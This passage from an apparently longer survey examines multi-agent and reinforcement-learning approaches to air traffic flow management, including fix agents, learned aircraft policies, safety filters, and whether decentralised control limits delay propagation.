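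In a summary from the same year, *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, Tumer and Agogino report cuts of up to 80% compared with the shared reward and 85% compared with Monte Carlo. These figures must come from the ground-delay experiment, because the plotted scores for spacing and rerouting are too close together for a cut of more than about 55%. A bad choice also did the most harm in the ground-delay experiment, since the only options were no delay, two hours or four hours. Monte Carlo had little chance of finding a good combination there, because forty agents with three settings each have about 12 quintillion combinations and the charts cover 500 steps.

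### Real traffic and larger scenarios

Agogino and Tumer (2009), in *Learning Indirect Actions in Complex Domains*, next had the agents send suggestions to human controllers in simulations based on historical traffic data from the New York area. The system performed up to 20% better than with controllers alone. This gain is much smaller than 80%, but the comparison is more relevant because controllers alone are closer to present practice than random settings are.

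By 2011 the researchers had moved from regional scenarios with up to 1,800 aircraft in a day to all of US airspace, with more than 6,000 aircraft in one hour. *Distributed Coordination of Agents For Air Traffic Flow Management* (Tumer and Agogino, 2011) reports "significant performance gains" at this scale but gives no percentage. The researchers had also built a faster simulator, FEATS, to reduce the computation needed for training. In 2012 they published a longer account of the fix agents, with tests on artificial traffic and on historical data from the Chicago and New York airspaces. Its best results were a cut of 80% compared with the shared reward and 90% compared with Monte Carlo, which was still the "industry approach".

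### Making sector limits binding

In all of these experiments, agents could exceed a sector's limit if they accepted the penalty. In 2013, *Addressing Hard Constraints in the Air Traffic Problem*, by Curran, Agogino and Tumer, made the limit absolute. It also made each of 35,844 aircraft, in 14 hours of traffic, an agent that chose its own ground delay of 0 to 10 minutes. The 2007 work had avoided using aircraft as agents, but Curran and colleagues chose them because each aircraft could have its own policy and the aircraft would be easy to divide into independent groups.

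A separate program, the greedy scheduler, enforces the limits. If a flight plan would put too many aircraft in any sector, the scheduler keeps that flight on the ground for another minute, and repeats this until no sector is over its limit. This is safe but wasteful, because the scheduler does not check whether delaying one flight a little longer might spare several others a wait. The agents look for such cases and choose their delays first. The scheduler then adds any further delay needed, and the reward depends on the total delay.

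Calculating an exact difference reward would require rescheduling about 35,000 flights once for each agent. Curran and colleagues instead grouped aircraft that use similar sectors and calculated the reward within each group, which made the method up to 1,000 times faster. Using fewer, larger groups took longer but gave better results, because the groups overlapped and an agent's reward left out its effect on aircraft in other groups.

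The agents performed up to 30% better than the greedy scheduler alone, a gain the researchers equate to hundreds of hours of delay saved in a day. This figure is easier to interpret than the earlier ones because it includes no congestion penalty. However, the agents started from the greedy solution, with every aircraft choosing zero delay, so the gain shows how much a search could improve on a simple rule. A central optimiser might have saved as much or more.

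None of this work appears to have entered service, although Tumer and Agogino called the method "readily deployable" in 2007. They identified one obstacle in 2008, when they wrote that the FAA would not accept black-box solutions and would want an explanation for each decision. In January 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* reported that no system in operation automated controllers' decision-making.

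### How decentralised the method is

Each fix agent chooses its setting without needing to know what the others have chosen. But the agents' rewards come from a simulation of the whole system, which needs every flight plan in the scenario and every agent's action. One computer could run all the agents, since each is only a short table of numbers. Training produces a list with one setting per fix, which somebody would have to send to the controllers. In use, this list would be a central flow plan, and only the search for it is divided among agents. OASIS at Sydney similarly had many software agents but one program that set the landing order.

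This weakens the argument that agents would respond faster than central planners. If one simulator run took only a second, planning four hours of traffic would take 35 minutes with the 2,100 runs in the 2007 comparison and more than 12 hours with the 44,100 runs. Faster computers and FEATS reduce these times, and agents could start from the previous plan when the forecast changes, but the agents would still have to wait for new simulations.

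The researchers needed the simulation to measure the global impact of local decisions. Tumer and Agogino's project poster, *Distributed Coordination of Agents for Air Traffic Flow Management*, lists the question of how to measure this impact, along with the risk that managing congestion locally may itself spread congestion. The difference reward measures the impact through a central calculation. Without it, an agent would see only its own surroundings, and could clear its sector by pushing traffic into the next one.

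In a more decentralised version, an agent could train in a central simulation, learn how to respond to the traffic it measures at its own fix, and then work without the simulator. The agents of 2007 could not do this because they had no inputs. *Learning Agents for Air Traffic Coordination*, a later position paper by Tumer, lists coordination between agents with limited information about the system among the problems still to solve.

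### The claim of fault tolerance

In a companion paper, *Evolving Distributed Agents for Managing Air Traffic*, Agogino and Tumer (2007) used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the better strategies, to train agents on a problem with 300 aircraft and two congested areas. They write that the agent-based approach "leads to better and more fault-tolerant solutions". The abstract supports the first part of this claim. Agents trained on the system's score did 40% better than an evolutionary algorithm without agents, and the difference reward added another 30%. However, the abstract reports no result for an agent that failed.

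The design gives some reason to expect performance to decline gradually as fixes fail. In the example with three fixes, if A stops working and lets all its traffic through while B and C still restrict theirs, the score falls only from −9 to −10. If B also fails, it falls to −19, and if all three fail, to −36. Each failure lowers the score more than the one before because the remaining fixes have less spare capacity to make up for it. A fix stuck at the wrong setting could do more harm than one that stops working, particularly if it kept requiring gaps of 50 miles after the congestion had cleared.

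Controllers would remain responsible for separation, and aircraft would keep a safe distance whatever gap an agent sets. Fault tolerance for separation therefore comes from the existing system, not the agents. However, every agent needs the shared simulator for new settings. If the simulator failed, the agents could keep their old settings, but these would gradually stop matching the traffic.

The 2009 New York study came closest to testing fault tolerance. Agogino and Tumer report that the gains "degrade gracefully" when fewer controllers follow the agents' suggestions. A controller ignoring an agent has much the same effect as the agent no longer making suggestions, so this is some evidence that the system tolerates that one fault. It does not cover wrong data or the loss of the simulator. Agogino and Tumer also call it technically dangerous to leave controllers out, because a fully automated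 system might be unable to react to sudden changes.

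## Policies learned by the aircraft themselves

The fix agents of 2007 learned constant settings. Researchers have since given each aircraft a policy, a function that takes what the aircraft currently observes and returns an action. The function is usually a neural network, which a computer trains by trial and reward in a simulator. After training, the aircraft can carry the network on board and use it without the simulator.

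Brittain and Wei's 2019 work was among the first of this kind, according to Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*. The simulated aircraft all flew at one altitude and could only speed up, slow down or keep their speed to stay 3 nautical miles apart, both in line and where routes crossed. Most later studies also leave out climbing and descending, which Carvell and colleagues see as a serious gap, since an aircraft has to descend to land.

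### How an aircraft learns a policy

In *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors*, Aloor and Balakrishnan (2026) at MIT trained simulated air taxis, small aircraft meant to carry passengers over cities, to fly through corridors. These are lanes of airspace that planners would reserve for such aircraft, which would eventually fly there without conventional air traffic control.

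Each aircraft observes its own heading and speed, its position relative to the corridor, and the relative positions of its goal and two nearest neighbours. Part of the network also passes on information about aircraft further away. The aircraft then chooses how fast to turn and how hard to accelerate or brake. It cannot stop and wait, because it must fly between 60 and 175 knots.

During training, an aircraft earns points for approaching the corridor, for entering and leaving it in the right order, and for reaching its goal. It loses points when a neighbour is closer than the minimum separation. The aircraft therefore learns to weigh separation against progress, and no rule forbids it from breaking the minimum.

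Training usually happens in one place, even though each aircraft later acts alone. If every aircraft learned by itself, its neighbours would keep changing their behaviour, and an action that worked earlier might stop working. A central trainer can see all the aircraft at once and judge the whole situation. It can also train one shared network on the experience of many aircraft. In flight, each aircraft runs its own copy of the network on its own observations. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution. (The difference reward for fix agents dealt with a related problem, how to tell one agent's contribution from everyone else's.)

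### Corridors and corridor networks

Aloor and Balakrishnan trained their policy with three aircraft and tested it with three, five and ten, in 100 random runs per case. In *Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks* (2026), Aloor, Govada and Balakrishnan trained a new policy with five aircraft in a single corridor, then tested it without further training on merges, splits and a network of 18 corridors, with 10 to 40 aircraft. Each aircraft received the location of its next corridor only as it left the previous one.

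| Layout | Aircraft | Minimum separation | Time inside the corridor's edges | Reached the goal in time | Time below the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single corridor | 3 | 300 m | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| Single corridor | 10 | 300 m | 94% | 92% | 14% |
| Two corridors in a row | 10 | 300 m | 94% | 83% | 17% |
| One corridor that splits | 10 | 300 m | 96% | 87% | 12% |
| Two corridors that merge | 40 | 150 m | 99% | 90% | 1.5% |
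| Two merges in a row | 40 | 150 m | 98% | 88% | 5.8% |
| Network of 18 corridors | 40 | 150 m | 96% | 97% | 3.3% |

The first four rows come from Aloor and Balakrishnan's study and the last three from its successor. Separation looks much better in the later study, partly because it halved the required minimum from 300 metres to 150. In the first study, aircraft that came too close in the crowded single corridor were on average 97 metres short of the minimum, so many of those cases would not count as violations in the second.

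The 18-corridor network was also less crowded than the training scenario, with 40 aircraft spread at about two per corridor instead of five in one. Each aircraft mainly reacts to its two nearest neighbours, so conditions in the larger network may have been similar to those in training. The double merge was harder. Some aircraft strayed so far from their routes to keep their distance that they ran out of time. A merge that feeds a single lane is also the layout most like the approach to a runway.

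Even losing separation for 3.3% of the flight is a lot. The shorter routes through the network take about two minutes at top speed, so each aircraft spends roughly four seconds too close to another. At 175 knots, an aircraft covers 150 metres in 1.7 seconds. Aloor and colleagues describe their policy as a layer that shapes the flow of traffic, with a separate safety system underneath to prevent collisions, and do not claim that the policy can handle these moments.

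Neither study compares its policy with a central scheduler or even a simple rule. The network study compares its policy only with ideal traffic, in which every aircraft flies its route at top speed without conflicts. At the peak, about 14 aircraft a minute left the network, close to the theoretical limit of 15 for such traffic. That limit probably reflects how fast aircraft entered the network, because a single corridor could carry 36 aircraft a minute at top speed with 150-metre gaps. The result therefore shows that the policy added little delay, but not that it would use a full corridor well. On average, aircraft flew about 8% further than the shortest route and took about 13.5% longer than an unimpeded flight, but on the slowest route the extra time was about 24%.

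In some tests, certain aircraft could fly no faster than 140 knots. Without being programmed to, faster aircraft slowed down behind them inside a corridor and overtook in the open space before the next one. This kept the faster aircraft within the corridor's edges.

The aircraft exchange no plans or schedules, but each needs accurate and timely positions for its neighbours, from ADS-B or its own sensors. Aloor and colleagues did not model missing messages, delays, position errors or wind. They expect that decentralisation this strong may sacrifice significant efficiency, which they could not measure in their experiments.

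### Two fleets with private policies

All the MIT aircraft use the same policy, but in practice several companies may share the airspace and may not want to reveal their policies to one another. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, simulated two delivery companies with ten drones each over Frisco, Texas. The drones flew along four fixed routes of about 10 kilometres, which met at two merging points and one crossing. Every three seconds, each drone could speed up, slow down or keep its speed.

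Each company trained its own network and shared data only among its own drones. Drones of both companies received the position and speed of nearby drones through Remote ID, a broadcast that the FAA requires of drones. The main baseline was a hand-written rule that sets a drone's speed from the distances between nearby drones and the next junction. If two drones came within 100 metres of each other, this counted as a near-collision and both were removed from the run.

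| Drones | Policies of the two fleets | Near-collisions per run | Arrivals out of 20 | Average flight time, fleet A and fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Rule and rule | 0.53 | 19.42 | 5.05 and 5.05 min |
| Identical | Learned and learned | 0.30 | 19.79 | 7.42 and 7.54 min |
| Identical | Learned and rule | 0.14 | 19.90 | 5.46 and 5.02 min |
| Fleet B weaker | Rule and rule | 0.77 | 18.53 | 5.88 and 7.13 min |
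| Fleet B weaker | Learned and learned | 0.22 | 19.55 | 7.23 and 8.94 min |
| Fleet B weaker | Learned and rule | 0.006 | 19.98 | 6.58 and 7.60 min |

Two learned fleets had fewer near-collisions than two rule-based ones, 43% fewer when the drones were identical and 71% fewer when they differed. The corridor studies lack a comparison like this. But each run covers about 12 minutes, so 0.22 near-collisions per run is still about one an hour among 20 drones.

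The learned fleets were also much slower. With identical drones, they took nearly 50% longer than the rule-based fleets. Sharifi and colleagues call a pair of learned fleets more efficient than a mixed pair because it earned more reward, but both fleets in the mixed pair arrived sooner. The learned fleets were slower because the reward barely penalises delay. It subtracts 1 point for a near-collision and 0.0001 for each three-second step, so one near-collision counts as much as more than eight hours of delay. A drone on course to arrive before the 18-minute limit therefore gains little by arriving sooner.

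Pairing a learned fleet with a rule-based one gave the safest results, possibly because the rule-based fleet followed a fixed rule and was therefore predictable. When both fleets were learning, each had to adapt to a partner that was also changing.

Sharifi and colleagues also conclude that the learned policies favour the company with better drones. The weaker drones took 24% longer than the better ones when both fleets had learned policies, but they also took 21% longer when both followed the rule. Most of the difference probably comes from the drones themselves, since the weaker ones' top speed was a third lower.

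### Arriving at a landing site

None of these aircraft had to queue for a runway. The nearest equivalent for air taxis is the queue at a landing site, or vertiport. Bertram and Wei's 2020 design surrounds the vertiport with rings, and arriving aircraft move inward from ring to ring until they land. The designers choose the number of rings and the direction of travel.

Their aircraft work out their actions from a Markov decision process, the type of model Mahboubi and Kochenderfer used for airports without towers, rather than from a trained network. *A Fast Markov Decision Process-Based Algorithm for Collision Avoidance* (Bertram, Wei and Zambreno, 2022) describes a method from the same line of work. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Computational Guidance with Separation Assurance for Autonomous Urban Air Mobility*, Yang and Wei also have each aircraft plan on board, by searching through possible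 actions and exchanging messages, but only during cruise.

In *Self-organized free-flight arrival for urban air mobility*, Waltz, Okhrin and Schultz (2024) dropped the rings and let the aircraft learn how to wait. Aircraft enter a circle with a radius of 800 metres through one of four gates and all fly at the same altitude. They cannot hover or change speed, and can only turn, by up to 5 degrees a second. Each aircraft observes the distance and direction of the landing site. It also observes every other aircraft's distance, direction, relative speed and heading, and how close the two will come if neither turns. Each aircraft also receives a signal showing whether it is its turn to land.

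Waltz and colleagues gradually raised the number of aircraft in training from a handful to as many as 25. When they started with 25, the policy learned nothing useful. After 100,000 training steps, the aircraft had developed holding patterns near the gates, much like those controllers use today, but they often came too close to one another. By the end of training, at two million steps, they had replaced these patterns with a single stream that circled the site. Whether the stream ran clockwise or anticlockwise depended on the random numbers used in training.

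In tests with 5 to 30 aircraft, 8 of 180 runs had an accident (two aircraft coming within 10 metres of each other). All eight involved 20 or more aircraft, and most of the problems started when an aircraft entered near a gate that another was passing. Waltz and colleagues then added a rule that closes a gate while any aircraft is within 300 metres of it, and after that there were no accidents. The aircraft did not learn this rule, which limits entry as NASA's module did at small airports.

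The landing order also follows a fixed rule rather than a learned policy. The aircraft nearest the site goes next, and each aircraft can work out which one that is. The landing procedure wastes capacity. A landing blocks the site for 60 seconds, and the next aircraft needs 30 to 45 seconds to fly in after its signal. If the signal comes only when the site is free, each landing takes at least 90 seconds, which allows at most 40 landings an hour instead of 60. At that rate, thirty aircraft arriving 15 seconds apart would spend about 1,100 seconds in the circle on average, which is consistent with the simulation, where they spent over 1,000. A scheduler that called each aircraft half a minute earlier would recover most of the loss.

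The policy also coped with position errors of 10 or 20 metres, and accidents occurred only at 100 metres. But the simulation seems to have used one wrong position per aircraft, which all the others shared, so they would always have agreed on which aircraft was nearest. If each had measured the distances separately, two aircraft might both have concluded it was their turn.

Waltz and colleagues tested the policy, without retraining it, on five 27-gram drones in a circle with a radius of 1.2 metres. The drones kept apart and landed one by one. One laptop calculated the commands for all five, using positions from a camera system, so the flights tested the learned behaviour but not the decentralised computing.

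### What aircraft have learned, and what they have not

| Task near an airport | Learned in simulation | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing and merging | Yes, in air-taxi corridors and on drone routes | Wake gaps that depend on aircraft size, wind, and descent |
| Holding | Yes, as a circling stream at one altitude | Stacks with several altitudes |
| Landing order | Seldom; Waltz and colleagues use a fixed rule | An order that the aircraft choose together to reduce total delay |
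| Missed approach | No | The whole task |

In the corridor studies, aircraft merge in the order they arrive. *Behavioral Learning of Aircraft Landing Sequencing* (2018) instead used probabilistic finite state machines to learn landing sequencing. These are simple programs that move between states at random with set probabilities.

For conventional airliners, the learned methods are at an earlier stage. Carvell and colleagues, from Britain's air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, trained a central policy for en-route traffic with one or two aircraft at a time. They wanted it to give instructions as a controller would, because a policy that adjusts headings in small steps sends too many radio commands. Their method combines several small turns into one instruction. With five basic actions, it did about as well as a policy with 37. The study does not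 cover approaches to airports.

For airports, the most important omission is the missed approach, in which an aircraft abandons its landing. Waltz and colleagues ended each training run as soon as the landing aircraft reached the site, so the policy was never trained on an aircraft coming back out. In real operations, that aircraft would climb from the middle of the circle into the stream of other aircraft.

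### The problem of assurance

A learned policy cannot be checked the way NASA's researchers could check their small-airport rules, by going through every arrangement of aircraft the rules allow. In the MIT network study, each aircraft observes 15 numbers about itself and its surroundings. One number takes only three values, but even if each of the other 14 took only ten, there would be 300 trillion combinations, and the network may respond differently to each. A proof would also have to cover how several aircraft react to one another over time.

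Testing is a weak substitute when accidents are rare. If one run in 60 of the landing-site simulation ended in an accident, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 180 runs. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without an accident.

Those runs would also be evidence only about the kind of traffic simulated. The first MIT policy broke the separation minimum 1% of the time with three aircraft, the number it had trained with, and 14% of the time with ten. Private policies make this harder. The two delivery fleets trained together, and Sharifi and colleagues do not report how either would behave with a fleet it had never encountered. If one company updates its network, the traffic changes for all the others. With ten companies, there would be 45 pairs of policies to test, and each update would affect nine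 of them.

A shared network brings a different risk because one aircraft's copy cannot serve as an independent check on another's. If the network misjudges a situation, all the aircraft in that situation may make the same mistake.

### Shielding a policy with a fixed rule

One reply is to accept that nobody can prove the policy safe, and to put something provable between it and the controls. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, do this with a safety filter. Before the flight, a computer works out a value V for every relative position, heading and speed of two aircraft. V is the closest they would ever come if both did their best to stay apart. The safety margin is then

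B = V − r

where r is the minimum separation. In flight, the filter lets the policy's action through if it satisfies

rate of change of B ≥ −γ × B

where γ is a positive constant. Otherwise, it changes the two aircraft's actions as little as possible to satisfy the condition. Suppose γ is 0.1 per second. With a margin of 400 metres, B may shrink by at most 40 metres a second, and with a margin of 100 metres by at most 10. The margin can get smaller and smaller but never reaches zero, whatever the network proposes.

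The guarantee assumes that both aircraft move as the model predicts and solve the same problem from the same data. If the other aircraft might not cooperate, a stricter version assumes it will do the worst thing possible.

The guarantee also covers only two aircraft. With three, the group can be unsafe even when each pair is safe by itself, because the turn that avoids one aircraft leads towards another. Choi and colleagues give an example in which all three aircraft try to avoid a collision and still come too close. Computing V for three or more aircraft together quickly becomes impractical.

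They train the policy to avoid such situations. They prove that an aircraft can avoid the conflict if it is safe from each neighbour and has no more than one neighbour within a certain range. The policy is therefore penalised in training when two or more neighbours are within that range and closing in. In simulated air-taxi traffic and in flights with small drones, this reduced conflicts while adding little time or distance. But the filter's guarantee now depends on the network keeping neighbours away, which nobody has proved it will do. The proof also considers only one aircraft, and does not show that its neighbours can avoid each other.

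The condition is poorly suited to a landing queue. For air taxis with a minimum separation of 2,200 feet, the range is 4,600 feet. In an evenly spaced line, every aircraft except the first and last has a neighbour on both sides, so the gaps would have to be at least 4,600 feet, and fewer than half as many aircraft could land as at the minimum separation. The range is cautious because it allows for aircraft meeting head-on, and a more exact test might permit smaller gaps in a line.

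*Time-To-Reach Separation and Safety Filtering* (Low, Aloor and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether the filter itself should be decentralised. It compares a central filter, a fully decentralised one, and one in which the aircraft follow a priority order. The central filter had the lowest average violation rate and the best efficiency, but took much longer to compute. Its violations were more frequent but less severe, so fewer of its runs passed overall. The priority-order filter completed the most missions safely, had half the violation rate of the fully decentralised one, and needed about 5 milliseconds per decision. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a trial of the underlying technique on a full-size aircraft, an F-16 test jet.

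The best decentralised result depended on a priority order that the aircraft shared. Near a runway, that order would have to match the landing order.

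## Does decentralised control stop delays from spreading

Nikumbh and colleagues (2011) cite no source for their claim that central routing lets "minor local delays" grow into regional congestion. It probably comes from Tumer and Agogino, whose 2007 paper on fix agents contains almost the same sentence. Tumer and Agogino repeated it in 2008, and Nikumbh and colleagues cite a later article by the pair on other points.

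Tumer and Agogino supported this claim only with the total US delay for 2005, which does not show how much of that delay had spread from smaller delays. *Empirical exploration of air traffic and human dynamics in terminal airspaces* (2017) still describes studies of how congestion builds up, spreads and clears as "not widely reported".

### How one delay causes another

A late aircraft can delay its later flights. Suppose an aircraft lands an hour late and has three more flights that day, with 20 minutes to spare at each stop. It leaves 40 minutes late, then 20 minutes late, then on time, bringing the total delay to two hours. If the crew moves to another aircraft after the late landing, and that aircraft has a similar timetable, its flights also run late and the total reaches three hours. Airlines may also hold a departure for connecting passengers. These knock-on delays depend on the airline's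 timetable, and air traffic control cannot add spare time to it after a late landing.

Delay also moves backwards along a route. When a sector is full, controllers hold back the aircraft heading for it, and those aircraft take up room in the sectors behind it. *From Aircraft Tracking Data to Network Delay Model* (2020) quotes the aviation consultancy CAPA, which called a lack of air traffic control capacity the biggest contributor to delay in Europe.

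It is hard to tell delays that have spread from delays that share a cause. *Data-driven modeling of systemic delay propagation under severe meteorological conditions* (2013) tests a model on 27 October 2010, when a huge storm system crossed the United States. New York's three main airports had long delays, and congestion stretched from the centre of the country to the east. The windstorm covered the same area, so a map of the delays cannot show how much of the congestion the wind caused directly. The modellers therefore entered the delays caused by the weather as inputs and simulated how they spread. They also concluded that cancellations, which end a chain of delay but leave passengers without their flight, rose with congestion.

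### One bad hour at one runway

Suppose 36 aircraft an hour arrive at a runway that can take 40, and for one hour low cloud cuts that capacity to 20. At the end of that hour, 16 aircraft are waiting. When capacity returns to 40, only four more aircraft land each hour than arrive, so the queue takes another four hours to clear. The longest wait is nearly 27 minutes, for an aircraft due 33 minutes into the bad hour. In total, 180 aircraft wait 40 hours, an average of 13 minutes each.

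These figures don't depend on who decides the landing order, as long as the gaps between aircraft stay the same. To shorten the queue, a decentralised system would have to land more aircraft or reduce the number arriving.

| What changes | Longest queue | Time to clear after the bad hour | Total waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 aircraft | 4 hours | 40 hours |
| The runway lands 24 in the bad hour instead of 20 | 12 | 3 hours | 24 hours |
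| The runway lands 44 an hour afterwards instead of 40 | 16 | 2 hours | 24 hours |
| Eight flights due in the bad hour cancel or go elsewhere | 8 | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| Planners hold flights back for a second bad hour that never comes | 32 | 9 hours | 160 hours |

Small changes in capacity have a large effect on waiting time because the queue clears so slowly. Four extra landings during the bad hour cut the total waiting by 40%. Agents could achieve this if they kept tighter gaps than controllers do, or chose a landing order that needs smaller gaps for wake turbulence. NASA's small-airport procedures did raise capacity, but at airports where the old rule allowed one aircraft at a time. Controllers at busy airports already space aircraft closely on approach, so there is less to gain.

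The last row of the table most strongly supports the claim that central planning reacts too slowly. Suppose planners expect two hours of cloud and hold enough flights on the ground to match, but the cloud lifts after one. Only 20 aircraft reach the runway in the next hour, although it could land 40. Those 20 landings are permanently lost, and the total waiting is four times as long. Real planners revise their programs and can keep some aircraft in the air as a reserve, so the loss would usually be smaller.

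This problem is common when thunderstorms close the routes into and out of New York's approach area. Traffic managers have to judge when the weather has improved enough to reopen a route, and may send one flight ahead to find out. *Pathfinders in the Sky* (2025) models how they decide to use such flights. The crew of the flight sent ahead sees the weather before the planners do, so information from aircraft could shorten the delay. But the crew can report by radio, and whoever manages the flow can then reopen the route for everyone.

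Agents could also reduce delays to later flights without shortening the queue, by choosing which aircraft wait. Suppose half of the aircraft have no time to spare before their next flight, and the other half have 40 minutes. If aircraft land first come, first served, those with no spare time delay their next flights by as long as they waited, a total of 20 hours. The others don't delay their next flights, because no aircraft waits longer than 27 minutes.

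If the aircraft without spare time always land first, they hardly wait, since only 18 arrive an hour and the runway always takes at least 20. The others wait up to 53 minutes, but pass on only the part above 40 minutes. The total wait is still 40 hours, but the delay to the aircraft's next flights falls from 20 hours to 2.5.

An airline knows how much time each of its aircraft has to spare, which a scheduler cannot tell from radar tracks alone. That is a good reason to give airlines or their aircraft a say in the landing order, but a weaker reason to remove the central scheduler, which could use the same information if the airlines supplied it. Either way, every airline would have an incentive to say that its aircraft had no time to spare. Aircraft at the back of the queue would also need enough fuel for a much longer wait.

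Finally, aircraft can wait earlier and elsewhere, which saves fuel and keeps the sectors around the airport from filling. This depends mostly on the forecast. An aircraft that slows by a tenth must start four hours out to absorb a 27-minute wait. In the example, it would have to slow down nearly three and a half hours before the cloud arrived.

### When neighbours protect their own sectors

Away from airports, there is a strong argument that decentralised decisions themselves spread congestion. In Europe, flow managers at each control centre propose restrictions to protect their own sectors, and a central body, the Network Manager, tries to reconcile them. *Regulation Zero 2* (2026) gives the example of thunderstorms over central Europe, when Munich, Vienna and Zurich may each restrict traffic without consulting the others. One centre's restriction can then push flights into a sector that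 another has already restricted, even when everyone's traffic forecasts are perfect.

Suppose each of the three centres has one sector that can take 30 flights an hour, and 36 flights are heading for Munich's sector and 28 for each of the other two. Munich sends its extra six flights to Vienna, which then has 34. Vienna sends four to Zurich, which then has 32 and must turn two away. The centres have changed flight plans 12 times, and two flights still have nowhere to go. A planner who saw all three sectors could send two flights from Munich to Vienna and two to Zurich, and delay two, changing six flights' plans once each. The example leaves out geography and the cost of the detours, but it shows how a local overload of six flights can disturb three regions when routing isn't centralised.

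Im, Delahaye and colleagues (2025), in *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation*, tested how much of this problem a simple common rule can remove. They used a month of real flight data for the airspace around Brest, in France, and made each of its 28 sectors an agent. An agent can delay the departure of the flights that enter Brest's airspace through its sector, by up to 30 minutes in steps of five. It tries to minimise

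Jᵢ = Lᵢ + κ × (the sum of the other sectors' overloads)

where Lᵢ is its own overload, meaning the number of aircraft above the limit multiplied by how long they stay above it. The number κ sets how much the agent cares about the others, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as about itself). The agents take turns, and no agent may create an overload where there was none before. Im and colleagues prove that the agents always stop after a finite number of changes, at a point where none of them can do better by changing its own plan alone.

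The agents were compared with two central methods. One was an optimiser that minimised the total overload. The other added flights to the schedule in order of departure, delaying each until it fitted. The table gives average results for a limit of ten aircraft per sector and for a harder test with a limit of seven.

| Method | Overload removed, limit of 10 | Overload removed, limit of 7 | Average departure delay, limit of 7 |
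|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that ignore the others (κ = 0) | 71% | 51.2% | 8.3 min |
| Agents that care about the others (κ > 0) | 99.0–99.3% | 80.2–80.6% | about 14.2 min |
| Central, first come, first served | 98.0% | 77.6% | 3.7 min |
| Central optimiser | 100% | 88.2% | 17.9 min |

The first row shows how much worse the agents do when each considers only its own sector. Suppose a flight crosses sector A, which is quiet, and then sector B, which is full. If A's agent ignores B, it gains nothing by delaying the flight. Even a tiny κ makes the agent prefer any delay that helps B without making A worse off. With κ at one millionth, the agents did nearly as well as with κ at 1, and no agent ever accepted more overload in its own sector to help another.

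The central optimiser did better when capacity was scarce. With a limit of seven, the agents left about two-thirds more overload than the optimiser did. Delays are most likely to spread when capacity is scarce, so this test is more relevant to the claim than the easier one.

The delay figures also weaken the case for the agents, which delayed flights almost four times as long as the first-come-first-served rule but removed only about three percentage points more overload. The delays were long because neither the agents nor the central optimiser had any incentive to keep them short. Im and colleagues then ran a further optimisation, which cut the average delay to 2.5 minutes for the agents and 2.6 for the central optimiser without adding overload to any sector. This step is not part of the agents' own procedure, and the researchers leave a decentralised version for future work.

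With 10,000 flights across Europe, and groups of sectors acting as 12 agents, the agents needed about 64 seconds to compute a plan. The central optimiser needed about 622 seconds, which is still short for a plan made hours ahead. The agents also share every flight plan and check the whole system for new overloads before each change, so only the decisions are decentralised. The tests assumed fixed capacities and exact flight times, so they show whether agents can make a good plan, but not whether they react faster than a central planner when the weather changes.

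### Bargaining with a referee

*Iterative Negotiation and Oversight*, also led by Im, gives the agents conflicting preferences and lets them bargain. Each of the three US centres proposes a route for every one of the 30 flights, choosing among five options per flight. The centres then trade tokens until they agree on one proposal, so a centre that gets the outcome it prefers compensates the others. If a centre has spent more tokens than it holds, a central authority gives that centre's costs more weight, and all three make new proposals. A setting controls how many rounds this usually takes.

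In 10,000 simulated negotiations, those with weak oversight usually ended after one round, with results about as good as choosing the first-round proposal that was best for the system as a whole. Strong oversight allowed more rounds, and the results came close to those of a central optimiser. Simple voting did worst. The first-come-first-served rule did about as well as negotiation with weak oversight.

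The results of the bargaining therefore improved as the central authority shaped the proposals more. Im and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off that each extra round leaves the centres less freedom to propose what they want. In some runs the agents slightly beat the central optimiser, which would be impossible if the optimiser had found the true optimum. The researchers attribute this to randomness in the search method that generates the proposals. The score measured the complexity of the traffic in each centre, not minutes of delay, so the study cannot show whether delay would have spread less.

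### Crossing streams and free flight

When aircraft keep themselves apart, avoidance manoeuvres can also spread. One aircraft turns to avoid another and comes too close to a third, which then has to turn as well. Hand, Mao and Feron (2010), in *Stability of Spatially Distributed, Intersecting Aircraft Flows Under Sequential Conflict Resolution Schemes*, examined whether such a chain could grow without limit. They call a flow stable if the aircraft resolve every conflict and none ever has to move more than a fixed distance.

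In their model, two endless streams cross at one altitude and one speed. As each aircraft enters a circle with a radius of 100 nautical miles, it moves sideways once, by the smallest distance that keeps it clear of everyone already inside. It then flies straight on. For two narrow streams, the largest sideways move is

d_max = d / |sin(θ/2)|

where d is the required separation and θ is the angle between the streams. With a separation of 5 nautical miles, this is 7.1 miles for streams that cross at a right angle. Spread over 100 miles, such a move is a turn of about four degrees, which adds a quarter of a mile to the path, or two seconds at 450 knots. The chain stops because later aircraft can slip into the corridors that earlier ones have opened.

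Hand and colleagues extended the result to wider streams, in which aircraft enter at random positions. The limits on how far aircraft move from the centre line grow with the stream's width and become unequal on the two sides. Aircraft that start up to 10 miles either side of the line may end up as far as 17 miles from it on one side and 37 on the other, although most stayed within the original width in simulation.

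The proof shows that, at least in this simple setting, aircraft choosing their own manoeuvres do not set off endless chains of avoidance. But the method still needs coordination, because the aircraft act one at a time, in order of entry, with exact knowledge of every aircraft's position and speed. The model also has no bottleneck, because aircraft can always move further sideways. Arrivals for one runway cannot, because they turn onto the same path. The angle between their streams therefore shrinks towards zero, and the formula's limit grows without bound. At 30 degrees, the limit is already 19 miles.

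In direct comparisons, centralised separation has performed slightly better than decentralised separation when information is perfect. In a 2001 study of free flight, Krozel and colleagues found that it was more stable and more efficient. Xue (2020), in *Urban Air Mobility Conflict Resolution*, points out that the study assumed perfect information and no delays in passing it on.

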